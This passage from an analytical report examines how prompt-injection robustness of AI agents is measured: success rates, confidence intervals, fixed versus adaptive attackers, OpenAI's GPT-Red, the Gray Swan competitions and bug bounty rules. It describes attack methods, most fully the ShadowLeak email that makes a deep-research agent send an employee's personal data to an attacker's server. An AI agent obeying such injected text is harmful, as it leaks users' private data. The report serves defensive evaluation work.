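| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 43.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 3.1% | 8.5% |

Both results can be true because the internal figure is the chance that a single query goes wrong, while the Gray Swan figure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works. If each query counts as an attempt, the internal rate of 0.21% per query implies at most a 3.1% chance of at least one failure in 15 attempts.

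Since 3.1% is still well below 8.5%, the number of attempts can't explain the whole difference. The attacks were different too. The internal test uses GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which OpenAI also used to train its models to resist injection. That training probably helped GPT-6 Astra more on the internal test than on attacks written by competition entrants.

The improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol fits this explanation. The failure rate fell about 18-fold on the internal test but only about threefold on Gray Swan's attacks. Converting the rates at 15 attempts to single-attempt rates with the formula makes the Gray Swan improvement about 3.5-fold. The Gray Swan improvement is probably the better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar attacks.

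An attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts could correspond to a single-attempt rate anywhere from about 0.6%, if attacks had an equal chance in every scenario, to 8.5%, if they always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest. OpenAI averages its estimates over "behaviors", the harmful actions that attackers try to cause, so a few that are easy to cause could account for most of the 8.5%.

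Gray Swan's attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use, and aimed at data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. Data theft is relevant to an agent that reads a mailbox, but none of the scenarios required a research report, and the test didn't measure whether hostile text led an agent to a wrong conclusion. The 8.5% therefore can't be used as an estimate for deep research.

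### How press accounts read these numbers

ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by a German IT company, opens by stating that the model fails in 8.5% of cases when attacks arrive through documents. Readers would probably take this to mean that about one hostile document in twelve works. If that were the single-attempt rate, the ceiling at 15 attempts would be 74%. Further down, the article refers to 8.5% of tested scenarios, which is closer, but a reader also needs to know that each scenario allowed 15 attempts.

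In OpenAI's internal tests, the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 99.79% of indirect ones, so direct attacks succeeded 0.01% of the time and indirect attacks 0.21%. The article describes a critical gap, but it compares the 99.99% with the 8.5% rather than with the 99.79%. Indirect injection is still the bigger problem, but the gap is much smaller than the article suggests.

ctsd also gives a failure rate of 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and concludes that it does noticeably better. That follows only if both models faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts.

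*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, between the model's 99.99% on direct attacks and its 97.13% on indirect ones. It also cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. Multiplying that cost by the 2.87% failure rate would not give an expected loss, because the test doesn't measure how often real attackers try or how often a successful injection becomes a breach. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* similarly notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% is a share of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production.

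The Decoder noted that at a success rate of about 3.8%, a sizable number of attacks would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. This is correct, because *k* attempts with an average success rate of *p* produce *k* × *p* successes on average, however much the chances vary between scenarios. At a rate of 3.77%, 1,000 attempts would produce about 38 successes on average. But all 38 might come from a few scenarios where the agent is vulnerable, so the figure doesn't mean that any particular mailbox would eventually leak.

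The right metric depends on whose risk is being assessed. If 1,000 employees of a company each receive one hostile email, the company should look at the expected number of successes. The ASR at 15 attempts is more relevant to a single employee who receives a new hostile email every working day for three weeks and asks for a report each day.

### Scores from 2026

The latest published figures come from different tests and allow different numbers of attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a page of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark of 19 scenarios that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, and the rate stayed near zero with 100 attempts. If every attempt had the same 0.1% chance of success in every scenario, the rate would have risen to about 9.5% with 100 attempts, so any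 successes were probably concentrated in very few scenarios.

Digital Applied (2026) reports an ASR of 0.41% in coding environments for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be a share of scenarios, in which case almost none were broken, or a share of attempts, in which case anywhere from 0.4% to 56% of scenarios could have been broken at least once in 200 tries. A share of attempts is more likely, because a test would need at least 244 scenarios for a single broken one to make up 0.41% or less.

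| Model | Test | ASR | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 78.6% | 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 200 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART benchmark | 0.1% | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Probably 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's internal test | 3.77% | 1 query |
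| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's competition attacks | 27.0% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal test | 0.21% | 1 query |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's competition attacks | 8.5% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's internal test | 2.87% | 1 query |

No test in the table covers both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, so the table can't be used to rank one company's models against the other's. The results suggest that a company's models can differ widely within a generation. On OpenAI's indirect tests, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often against GPT-6 Sol as against GPT-6 Astra, so someone assessing a research agent needs to know which model it runs on.

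PromptArmor, a security vendor, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of long business tasks is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses that others miss. But if the claim is right, it shows that a perfect score on one set of attacks guarantees little protection against another.

Newer models have since appeared, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026). The older scores may not apply to them, even as a minimum level of robustness. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found jailbreak resistance had worsened in both GPT-6.2 models and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Jailbreaks are a different problem from injected emails, but the finding shows that robustness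 can fall from one version to the next.

### What a result of zero leaves open

An agent that resists every attack in a test may still have a true attack success rate above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a true rate of 14%, 20 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time.

Testers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. When no attack succeeds, the interval starts at zero and its upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing no success is exactly 5%:

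upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 attempts, this is 13.9%. For larger tests, 3/*n* is a good approximation, so 300 attempts without a success leave room for a true rate of about 1%. (Some software reports 16.8% for 20 attempts because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the interval.)

These limits change how some of the zeros in published tests look.

| Result | Successes | Upper limit |
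|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Rashidi's office tasks, injection in the first tool's result | 0 of 20 runs | 14% |
| The same, counting only runs in which the model received the injection | 0 of 11 runs | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 0 of 129 scenarios | 2.3% |
| OpenAI's dots, one email revised repeatedly | 0 of 2,638 attempts | 0.11% |
| OpenAI's dots, emails delivered in bulk | 0 of 16,600 emails | 0.02% |

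The last limit is probably too low, because the formula assumes the emails were independent, but OpenAI delivered them in only 100 runs. If each run either resisted every attack or fell to all of them, the effective sample size would be 100 and the upper limit would be 3%. The correct limit is likely between these two figures.

Repeating attempts in a few scenarios can make the attack success rate look more precise than it is. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in each of 20 scenarios, and the attack always succeeds in two scenarios and never in the others. The success rate is 10% of 2,000 attempts. Treating all 2,000 as independent gives a confidence interval of about 9% to 11%. But for estimating how the agent would do in new scenarios, there are only 20 independent cases, and two successful attacks in 20 give an interval of about 1% to 32%. More attempts in the same scenarios would hardly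 narrow it.

Rates above zero also need confidence intervals. OpenAI's example email worked 50% of the time, but the number of runs was not stated. Five successes in ten runs would give an interval of 19% to 81%, and 50 in 100 would give 40% to 60%. In OpenAI's early tests of deep research, one attack succeeded among 985 text samples and one among 181 samples with images, so the upper limits on the success rates are about 0.6% and 3%.

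Small differences between models are even harder to establish. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's indirect tests of the GPT-5.6 models, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI would need roughly 3,600 independent attempts on each model to show that Luna resists attacks better than Sol, and more if the attempts share scenarios.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among attacks like those tested. Willison (2026) discussed a case in which all 6,000 injection attempts failed. If those attempts were independent, the upper confidence limit on the success rate would be 0.05%. Willison accepted that training had made such attacks much harder, but he still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

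## Fixed test sets and attackers that adapt

A test result applies only to attacks like those the tester used, so it matters who wrote them and whether the writer could see how the agent responded. A fixed test set is a list of attacks written in advance and run unchanged against every system. An adaptive attacker is a person or program that changes its attacks based on how the target responds. The same model can get a perfect score on a fixed test set and fail fairly often against an adaptive attacker.

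### What a fixed list is good for

A tester with a list of 500 hostile emails can cheaply run it against each new version of an agent, without hiring a skilled attacker. Every version gets the same emails, so a change in the results comes from the agent or from chance. Outsiders can repeat the test too. For example, AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Debenedetti and colleagues built, is part of a UK government software collection, and anyone can run it on a model of their choice with a few commands.

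Fixed lists are especially useful for regression checks, in which a developer reruns old attacks to see whether a new version has lost its resistance to them. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Even an easy list can reveal a regression, because a model that used to resist every email may start failing on some.

Failing a fixed test is much stronger evidence of vulnerability than passing it is of resistance. An agent that obeys an old, published attack email is clearly vulnerable, because any attacker can copy that email, but one that ignores it may still obey a different email. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming, describes a fixed set as measuring robustness to a "frozen distribution", which a real attacker has no reason to stay within.

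Fixed test sets also get easier over time, because developers train against the same kinds of attack. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it does this for its browser agent. An automated attacker finds a new class of injection, and the company then trains updated models against it, starting with the attacks that currently work. This training makes any public test set with similar attacks easier, even if nobody trained for the test itself.

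### The connector tests that OpenAI retired

Two of OpenAI's tests show how this happens. Both hid instructions in tool output. "Connectors" used known attacks against connected data sources, and "Search and Function-Calling" used stronger attacks in largely the same format. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for several generations of models, where 1.000 is a perfect score.

| Model | Connectors | Search and Function-Calling |
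|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

If the scores are shares of attacks resisted, the failure rate on Connectors fell from 35.1% to 2.9% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. From GPT-5.4 on, no model failed more than 0.2% of the time, so the test had become too saturated to distinguish the models. OpenAI doesn't state how many attacks it used, which limits what we can conclude from even a perfect score.

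The models' scores still differed on Search and Function-Calling. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than GPT-5.4 but failed 9% of the time. Yet when OpenAI updated two of the GPT-5.6 models in August, it published only the Connectors result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, lists Connectors scores between 0.998 and 1.000 for four models, all at their lowest reasoning settings.

A month later, OpenAI retired both tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, saying that recent models had saturated them. This is clearly true of Connectors. On Search and Function-Calling, the best score in the earlier card was 0.946. GPT-6 Astra may well have scored close to 1.000, given how much it improved on other tests, but OpenAI doesn't give its score, so readers can't check this.

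It makes sense to stop using a saturated test to measure progress. But dropping its results from the system card is harder to justify, because outsiders can no longer see whether a later model has become worse at resisting known attacks on connectors. OpenAI may still run the test internally, and one line in each card would be enough to report the result.

OpenAI replaced the retired tests with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. The company explained in an August 3 addition to the web version of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* that GPT-Red attacks models in scenarios similar to those of a public competition on indirect injection. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a perfect score on Connectors, failed on 3.77% of queries against GPT-Red.

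The GPT-5.6 models also ranked differently on the two tests. Luna had the lowest score of the three on Search and Function-Calling but resisted GPT-Red best in the figures TechRepublic reported. The differences are small, so neither ranking is a good reason to choose one of these models for a research agent.

### Changing the attacks and keeping the agent

The OpenAI tests differ in both their scenarios and their attacks, so it is hard to tell how much adaptation contributed. An experiment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, isolates the effect of adaptation better. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, tested agents running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. This version resisted previously tested attacks much better than the previous one.

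CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red-teamers develop new attacks for this model. The red-teamers used a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace, and CAISI measured success on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Because CAISI tested on held-out tasks, the result shows that the new attacks didn't just exploit quirks of the tasks the red-teamers had seen. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the user's setup.

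The model is old now, and the 81% figure doesn't tell us how current agents would do. But the study shows that a model can make real progress on a published test and still be easy to attack. A developer who looked only at the 11% would have badly underestimated the risk.

CAISI also broke down the results by the attacker's goal. Across five goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts, the average rose only to 80%, so some cases must have been much more resistant than others. The average counts a harmless email the same as stolen files, which is a good reason to publish a rate for each goal.

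Fixed tests can be just as misleading about defences added to a model. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The researchers attacked each one with methods tuned to it, and also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

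Two of the defences simply remind the model what the user wants. One marks which text is trusted, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Pan and colleagues' defence for research agents is similar to the second, because it repeats the user's question at each planning step. They tested it against false documents rather than injected instructions, so it may resist adaptive attacks better, but the AgentDojo result is a reason to test it against attackers who know about it.

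The researchers gave the attacker ample computing power and didn't study how hard each defence was to break, so these rates don't predict how often an attack emailed by a stranger would work. They also warn that results for different defences may not be comparable, because they followed each defence's own test procedure. The study does give reason to doubt that an agent is secure just because attacks in a fixed test almost never succeed.

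Later studies also found this gap, though it was usually smaller. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a filter that tries to recognise injected text. On an agent using GPT-4o-mini, it stopped all of the fixed attacks, but 28.0% of adaptive ones succeeded. Of five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, only Progent, which enforces rules on an agent's tool calls, also withstood the adaptive attacks. This is consistent with the case for restricting what an agent can do as well as trying to make it recognise attacks, but one study with one attacker isn't conclusive.

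*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded as much as 50.0% of the time against defences that had low attack success rates on fixed attacks. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the fixed rate came from 420 cases and the adaptive rate from 40 that the study describes as a vulnerable subset. With 40 cases, a rate of 50% also has a confidence interval of about 34% to 66%. A tester should run both kinds of attack on the same cases to measure what adaptation adds.

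### A public competition

Paying people to attack agents is another way to get new attacks. In the three-week competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. The security company Gray Swan ran it, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and CAISI contributed to the analysis. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a graphical interface. In one, the user asks the agent for urgent emails, and an attacker uses a message to try to make it hide an important deadline.

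Participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause. They did not know which model they were attacking, because the site gave each model a random name for each participant. The organisers also asked developers to turn off any separate filters. The results therefore describe the models more than finished products, and participants had more favourable conditions than a stranger sending a malicious email normally would.

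Participants made more than 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3% and Kimi K2 at 4.8%. The highest rate is 17 times the lowest, but the gap is only roughly threefold when counting scenarios in which a model failed at least once. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37 scenarios of the main competition and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

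A competition has its own biases. The 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts, so the rates largely reflect what a few dozen people tried. Participants could also reuse attacks that worked. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates but not close variants, and one participant's family of 63 near-identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

### Attacks that transfer downward

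After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues turned 2,679 of the successful attacks into a fixed test set and ran it on every model. The attacks' success rate on other models depended heavily on which model they had originally succeeded against.

| Model the attacks had broken | Attacks | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
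| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | More than 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* lists among the main findings that attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The published rates also fit a simpler explanation, that beating a robust model takes a better attack, and better attacks work more often on all models.

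The score on a fixed test depends on which models the attacks were originally used against. Most attacks in this set had succeeded against weak models, because those models failed most often. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the 2,679 attacks, or about 67. The set included 44 attacks (1.6%) that had succeeded against it before. At least half of these worked again, so they probably account for a third or more of its failures. If the set had contained only attacks on other models, Claude Opus 4.5 would have looked considerably safer.

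The fixed set also changed which model looked worst. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest success rate in the live competition by a wide margin, but on the rerun it failed 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

Building tests from attacks that worked in the past has another problem. Many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had broken, because the outcome is partly chance. Suppose a tester collects emails that each fooled an agent once, then finds that only 60% of them fool the next version. The old version might also have resisted 40% of them on a second try, so the tester has to rerun it to find out whether the new version is more resistant. Dziemian and colleagues made only one attempt per attack and model, and recommend several in future.

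### An attacker trained by self-play

Competitions are slow and expensive, so OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to do the attacking. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's July summary of the work, the model learned through self-play, training at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for causing valid failures, such as a successful injection, while the defenders earned them for resisting and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

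OpenAI then tested it on a copy of the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training, so this is good evidence that its skill carries over to new settings. (It has also attacked a live vending agent successfully.)

The comparison with people is less clear, because it depends on how many attempts each side made. The 13% may come from the original competition, where GPT-5.1 joined only in the second wave and received fewer attempts than the other models. The full paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), adds a baseline from GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. GPT-5.5 roughly matched people when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could test its attacks on the target. GPT-Red did much better still. Some of GPT-Red's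 lead over people therefore probably comes from repeated access to the target, and the rest from training.

### Testing a model with the attacker that trained it

OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6 and then to test it. Wallace and colleagues say they wanted such an attacker for training because collections of attacks from people or older models are small, and a model can quickly overfit to their patterns while remaining vulnerable to attackers that adapt. The worry about the test is that a model might overfit to GPT-Red in the same way.

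The test is probably still informative. GPT-Red writes new attacks instead of drawing on a list, so a model can't pass by memorising them. OpenAI also measured success in environments held out from training. And if a model still falls for 3.77% of GPT-Red's attempts after training against it, the model remains vulnerable.

A low rate is much harder to interpret. GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI began using it to train GPT-5.6. It can revise an attack after seeing how GPT-5.6 responds, but it learned its general approach against earlier defenders. GPT-5.6 could learn that approach during training without GPT-Red being able to develop a new one in response. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends the opposite order, in which the attacker responds to the finished defence.

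The published results suggest that models resist attacks better when they are familiar with them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 9% of the fixed attacks in Search and Function-Calling, more than twice its rate against GPT-Red, even though an adaptive attacker should be the harder test. The two rates are hard to compare because the scenarios differed and OpenAI divides GPT-Red's successes by all its queries to the defending model, which may include early drafts. By that measure, an attacker that first succeeded in a scenario on its twentieth query would score only 5%. But GPT-6 Astra also improved much more against GPT-Red than on Gray Swan's attacks, which is also consistent with an effect of familiarity.

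OpenAI calculates GPT-Red's 84% rate against GPT-5.1 as a share of scenarios but its 3.77% rate against GPT-5.6 Sol as a share of queries, so the drop between them does not measure how much the model improved.

Testing with held-out attackers, whose attacks the developer did not use in training, helps with the problem of familiarity. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, half of the prompts in the fixed set came from a held-out attacker. The attackers in the multi-turn test were also held out, and OpenAI describes them as quite different from those used in training. The model improved on both tests, which is decent evidence that its resistance to jailbreaks extends beyond the attackers used in its training.

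Testing in a held-out environment shows whether a model can resist a familiar attacker in a new setting, such as a calendar instead of a mailbox, but testing whether it can resist an unfamiliar approach takes a new attacker. An outside team probably makes a better held-out attacker than another model from the same company, which may attack in much the same way as the first.

Gray Swan's competition attacks are a useful outside check on GPT-6 Astra's prompt injection results against GPT-Red, but the set is fixed. The attacks come from competitions held in early 2026, months before GPT-6 Astra's release in September, so the participants were adapting to other models. Attacks developed against weaker models tend to fail against robust ones, so the 8.5% success rate at 15 attempts may understate what the same people could do against GPT-6 Astra. The rate may also overstate the danger from ordinary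 attackers, because Gray Swan selected the attacks from a much larger number of attempts.

Attacks from a held-out attacker don't stay held out either. After the earlier competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks that had worked on its models, to help make them more robust. This is worthwhile, but it means that a later model may have trained on part of the test. For this reason, Gray Swan plans to run a new competition every quarter, with new scenarios and current models.

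For an agent that reads a mailbox, a tester could keep a fixed list of emails as a regression check and hire an outside team to attack each major version. The tester should publish the two attack success rates separately, because a long list of old emails could hide the team's successes in a combined rate.

### When an adaptive attack fails

An adaptive attacker can fail because the agent is robust or because the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a training method for resisting injection, used fixed attacks in its main tests. It also tested PISmith, an automated attacker that learns from its successes, but against most combinations of model and defence PISmith never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

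A control run would help show whether an attack failed because the agent resisted it or because the attacker was weak. Suppose a tester's automated attacker writes hundreds of emails and never gets a research agent to put a private address into a web search. The tester can run the same attacker against an older model, or against the agent without its defences, with the same mailbox and number of attempts. If the attacker succeeds there, the original result is evidence that the newer model or the defences helped. If it fails there too, the tester needs a better attacker before drawing any conclusion. GPT-Red passes this kind of check, because OpenAI reports that it could break nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5.

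The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker may not have learned anything useful after ten tries. *AutoPI* therefore reports the share of scenarios in which the attacker has succeeded after different numbers of attempts. If that share is still rising at the last attempt, the final figure depends mostly on when the tester stopped.

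## What makes a reported success rate reproducible

In 2025, outside researchers told OpenAI about an email attack on ChatGPT's deep research, and later wrote that it worked every time. OpenAI has since described what looks like the same attack and says it worked half the time. To tell whether these figures conflict, a reader needs to know whether the attack works again on the same system, whether another team could repeat the test, and whether the two rates measure the same thing. A result can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, an attack may work every day for the people who wrote it, even though they never published enough detail for anyone else to try it.

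### Whether the attack works again

In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. The program covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. To qualify, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. The rule applies to ChatGPT agent and "similar agentic products", which presumably include deep research.

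OpenAI doesn't say how many runs a reporter should make. If an attack succeeds in 5 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 24% to 76% by the Wilson method, a common choice for small samples, or 19% to 81% by a more cautious method. An attack with a true rate of 40% would succeed at least five times in ten runs 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would succeed fewer than five times 17% of the time. Ten runs are enough to recognise an attack that almost always or almost never works, but not to tell whether one near the threshold is above or below it.

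The strongest argument for the rule is that it helps with triage, the sorting of incoming reports by urgency. Staff have to confirm each report, and an attack that works half the time will almost certainly succeed within five runs. If it works only 5% of the time, they need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and deep-research runs are slow. They need about as many again to check a repair, because an attack that rarely worked would probably fail in a few runs even without the repair.

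However, an attacker doesn't need a reliable attack. Emailing 1,000 people costs very little, and if every recipient's agent reads the message, a 5% success rate means leaks from 50 mailboxes on average. A 50% attack sent to 20 people produces an average of 10 leaks, yet only the 50% attack meets OpenAI's rule. The rule also gives a researcher whose attack works 40% of the time a reason to keep refining it instead of reporting it, while the flaw stays open. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that exceptional critical findings can now earn that amount, though a hijacked agent wouldn't necessarily qualify.

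One logged run is enough to prove that the flaw exists if the tester's server receives an address that appears only in the test mailbox. A better rule might accept three logged leaks in 60 runs as a valid report and use the rate only to decide how urgent it is. OpenAI has some room to do this, since it may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they give a direct path to user harm and have a clear remedy. It is unclear whether an unreliable hijack would qualify.

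The other large developers set no percentage in their published rules, as far as these programmes go.

| Programme | What the reporter must show | Minimum success rate | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Third-party text reliably hijacks an agent and causes harm or a leak | 50% | Jailbreaks |
| Microsoft, Copilot | A flaw that reproduces on the latest version | None | Injections that affect only the attacker |
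| Anthropic, public programme | Reproducible steps and a working proof of concept | None | Model content and responses, including jailbreaks |
| Google, AI products | A security effect, such as changed account data or leaked information | None reported | Injections and jailbreaks as such |

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* asks reporters for the ID of the conversation in which the attack happened. Staff can probably use it to look up the successful run instead of waiting for the attack to work again, which would make a success rate less necessary. Microsoft also pays up to $12,000 for a complete report of a critical information leak, but only a tenth of that for an incomplete one.

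In a 2024 version of its severity scale for AI systems, Microsoft rated an injection that steals another user's data as critical if it required no action from the victim, and as important if the victim had to click. Microsoft also considered ease of exploitation, so a low success rate could lower the rating without disqualifying the report. This seems more sensible than rejecting every report below a cut-off rate.

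Microsoft's standing Copilot programme covers personal accounts. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a one-month programme for work accounts that included Copilot in Outlook, OneDrive and SharePoint, but only participants in a hacking event could enter. It excluded flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions", which might rule out an email attack that works only when the user words a request unusually.

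Google's AI bug bounty programme, launched in October 2025, probably pays for the effect of an attack, whatever the method. That would explain why press accounts seem to disagree about prompt injections. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that they are out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists them among the flaws covered. SecurityWeek lists leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval as in scope, with a top reward of $15,000. In earlier criteria, Google (2023) likewise excluded incorrect model output that offered no feasible path to harm.

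Anthropic limits its public programme to flaws in infrastructure and code. The policy, last changed in May 2026, doesn't mention injected emails, so a reporter would have to show that the leak is a product flaw, not just an undesirable model response. Anthropic has apparently accepted this argument at least once, since The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* lists it among the companies that paid.

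These programmes give researchers little reason to look for misleading content. Microsoft's scale classes an attack that only influences what the model writes as a "content-related issue", and the work-account programme excluded factually incorrect content. A researcher who reported an email with a false onboarding policy could therefore be paid nothing, even if the email corrupted every report it reached.

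### ShadowLeak: 100% or 50%

The security company Radware found the attack behind the 100% figure. Its technical account, *ShadowLeak*, describes a ChatGPT user who has connected Gmail to deep research and allowed it to browse the web. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks for research on the day's emails, the agent reads the attacker's email, finds an employee's name and address in a genuine email from the personnel department, and sends both to the attacker's server by opening a web address that contains them. The user doesn't have to open the attacker's email or approve anything.

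The request comes from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so an employer who monitors its own network would not see it. OpenAI originally banned made-up web addresses to prevent this kind of leak, but by June 2025 the ban had either lapsed or failed.

Radware's earliest versions of the attack failed because the agent recognised them as malicious. Some later versions got the agent to contact the server, but without sending the private data. Radware reports that its final version had a 100% success rate "in repeated tests", but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

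Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports. Bugcrowd passed the report to OpenAI the next day, and Radware added a more reliable version of the attack. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it resolved on September 3. OpenAI confirmed to The Record that the report came through its bug bounty, which did not have the 50% rule at that time.

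The 50% figure comes from OpenAI's March 11, 2026 post on designing agents to resist injection. The post attributes the email to external security researchers and doesn't name Radware in its text, but the user request is almost identical to the one in Radware's account. OpenAI left out the end of the email, and the part it printed matches Radware's example nearly word for word. The two companies are almost certainly describing the same research, but neither says whether both percentages are for the same version of the email.

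The simplest explanation for the gap would be that Radware and OpenAI tested different versions of the email. Radware's *ShadowLeak*, an advisory for businesses dated September 18, 2025, reports that a simple version worked roughly half the time in repeated runs and that a more elaborate one succeeded considerably more often. OpenAI may have tested the version it received first. However, the part of the email OpenAI printed already has some of the pretext that Radware associates with the improved version, which counts against this explanation. The part OpenAI cut could still differ.

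Several other things could account for some or all of the difference:

- OpenAI may have tested a later version of the product. Radware noticed that the restrictions on suspicious addresses did not behave the same way every time, and OpenAI may have tightened them before its own test.
- OpenAI ties its rate to one exact request. Radware gives that request as an example, but doesn't say whether all its successful runs used it.
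- The two may have counted different outcomes. OpenAI says only that the attack "worked", which could mean that the agent contacted the server or that the private data arrived.
- The test mailboxes may have held different numbers of other messages, or messages that made the hostile one look more or less plausible.
- Chance could explain the gap if both tests were small. Five successes in five runs and five in ten do not differ significantly, whereas 20 in 20 and 10 in 20 clearly do.

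The version explanation seems the most likely, because Radware itself reports both a rate of about half and a much higher one. No published account settles the question, but OpenAI could settle it by saying which email it tested and when.

### What another team needs to repeat the test

Someone who wanted to repeat either ShadowLeak test would need nine pieces of information. Most are missing from both accounts.

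| Information | Radware's 100% | OpenAI's 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model version | ChatGPT deep research with Gmail and browsing; no model version | ChatGPT; no model version |
| Date of the test | Around June 2025 | Not stated |
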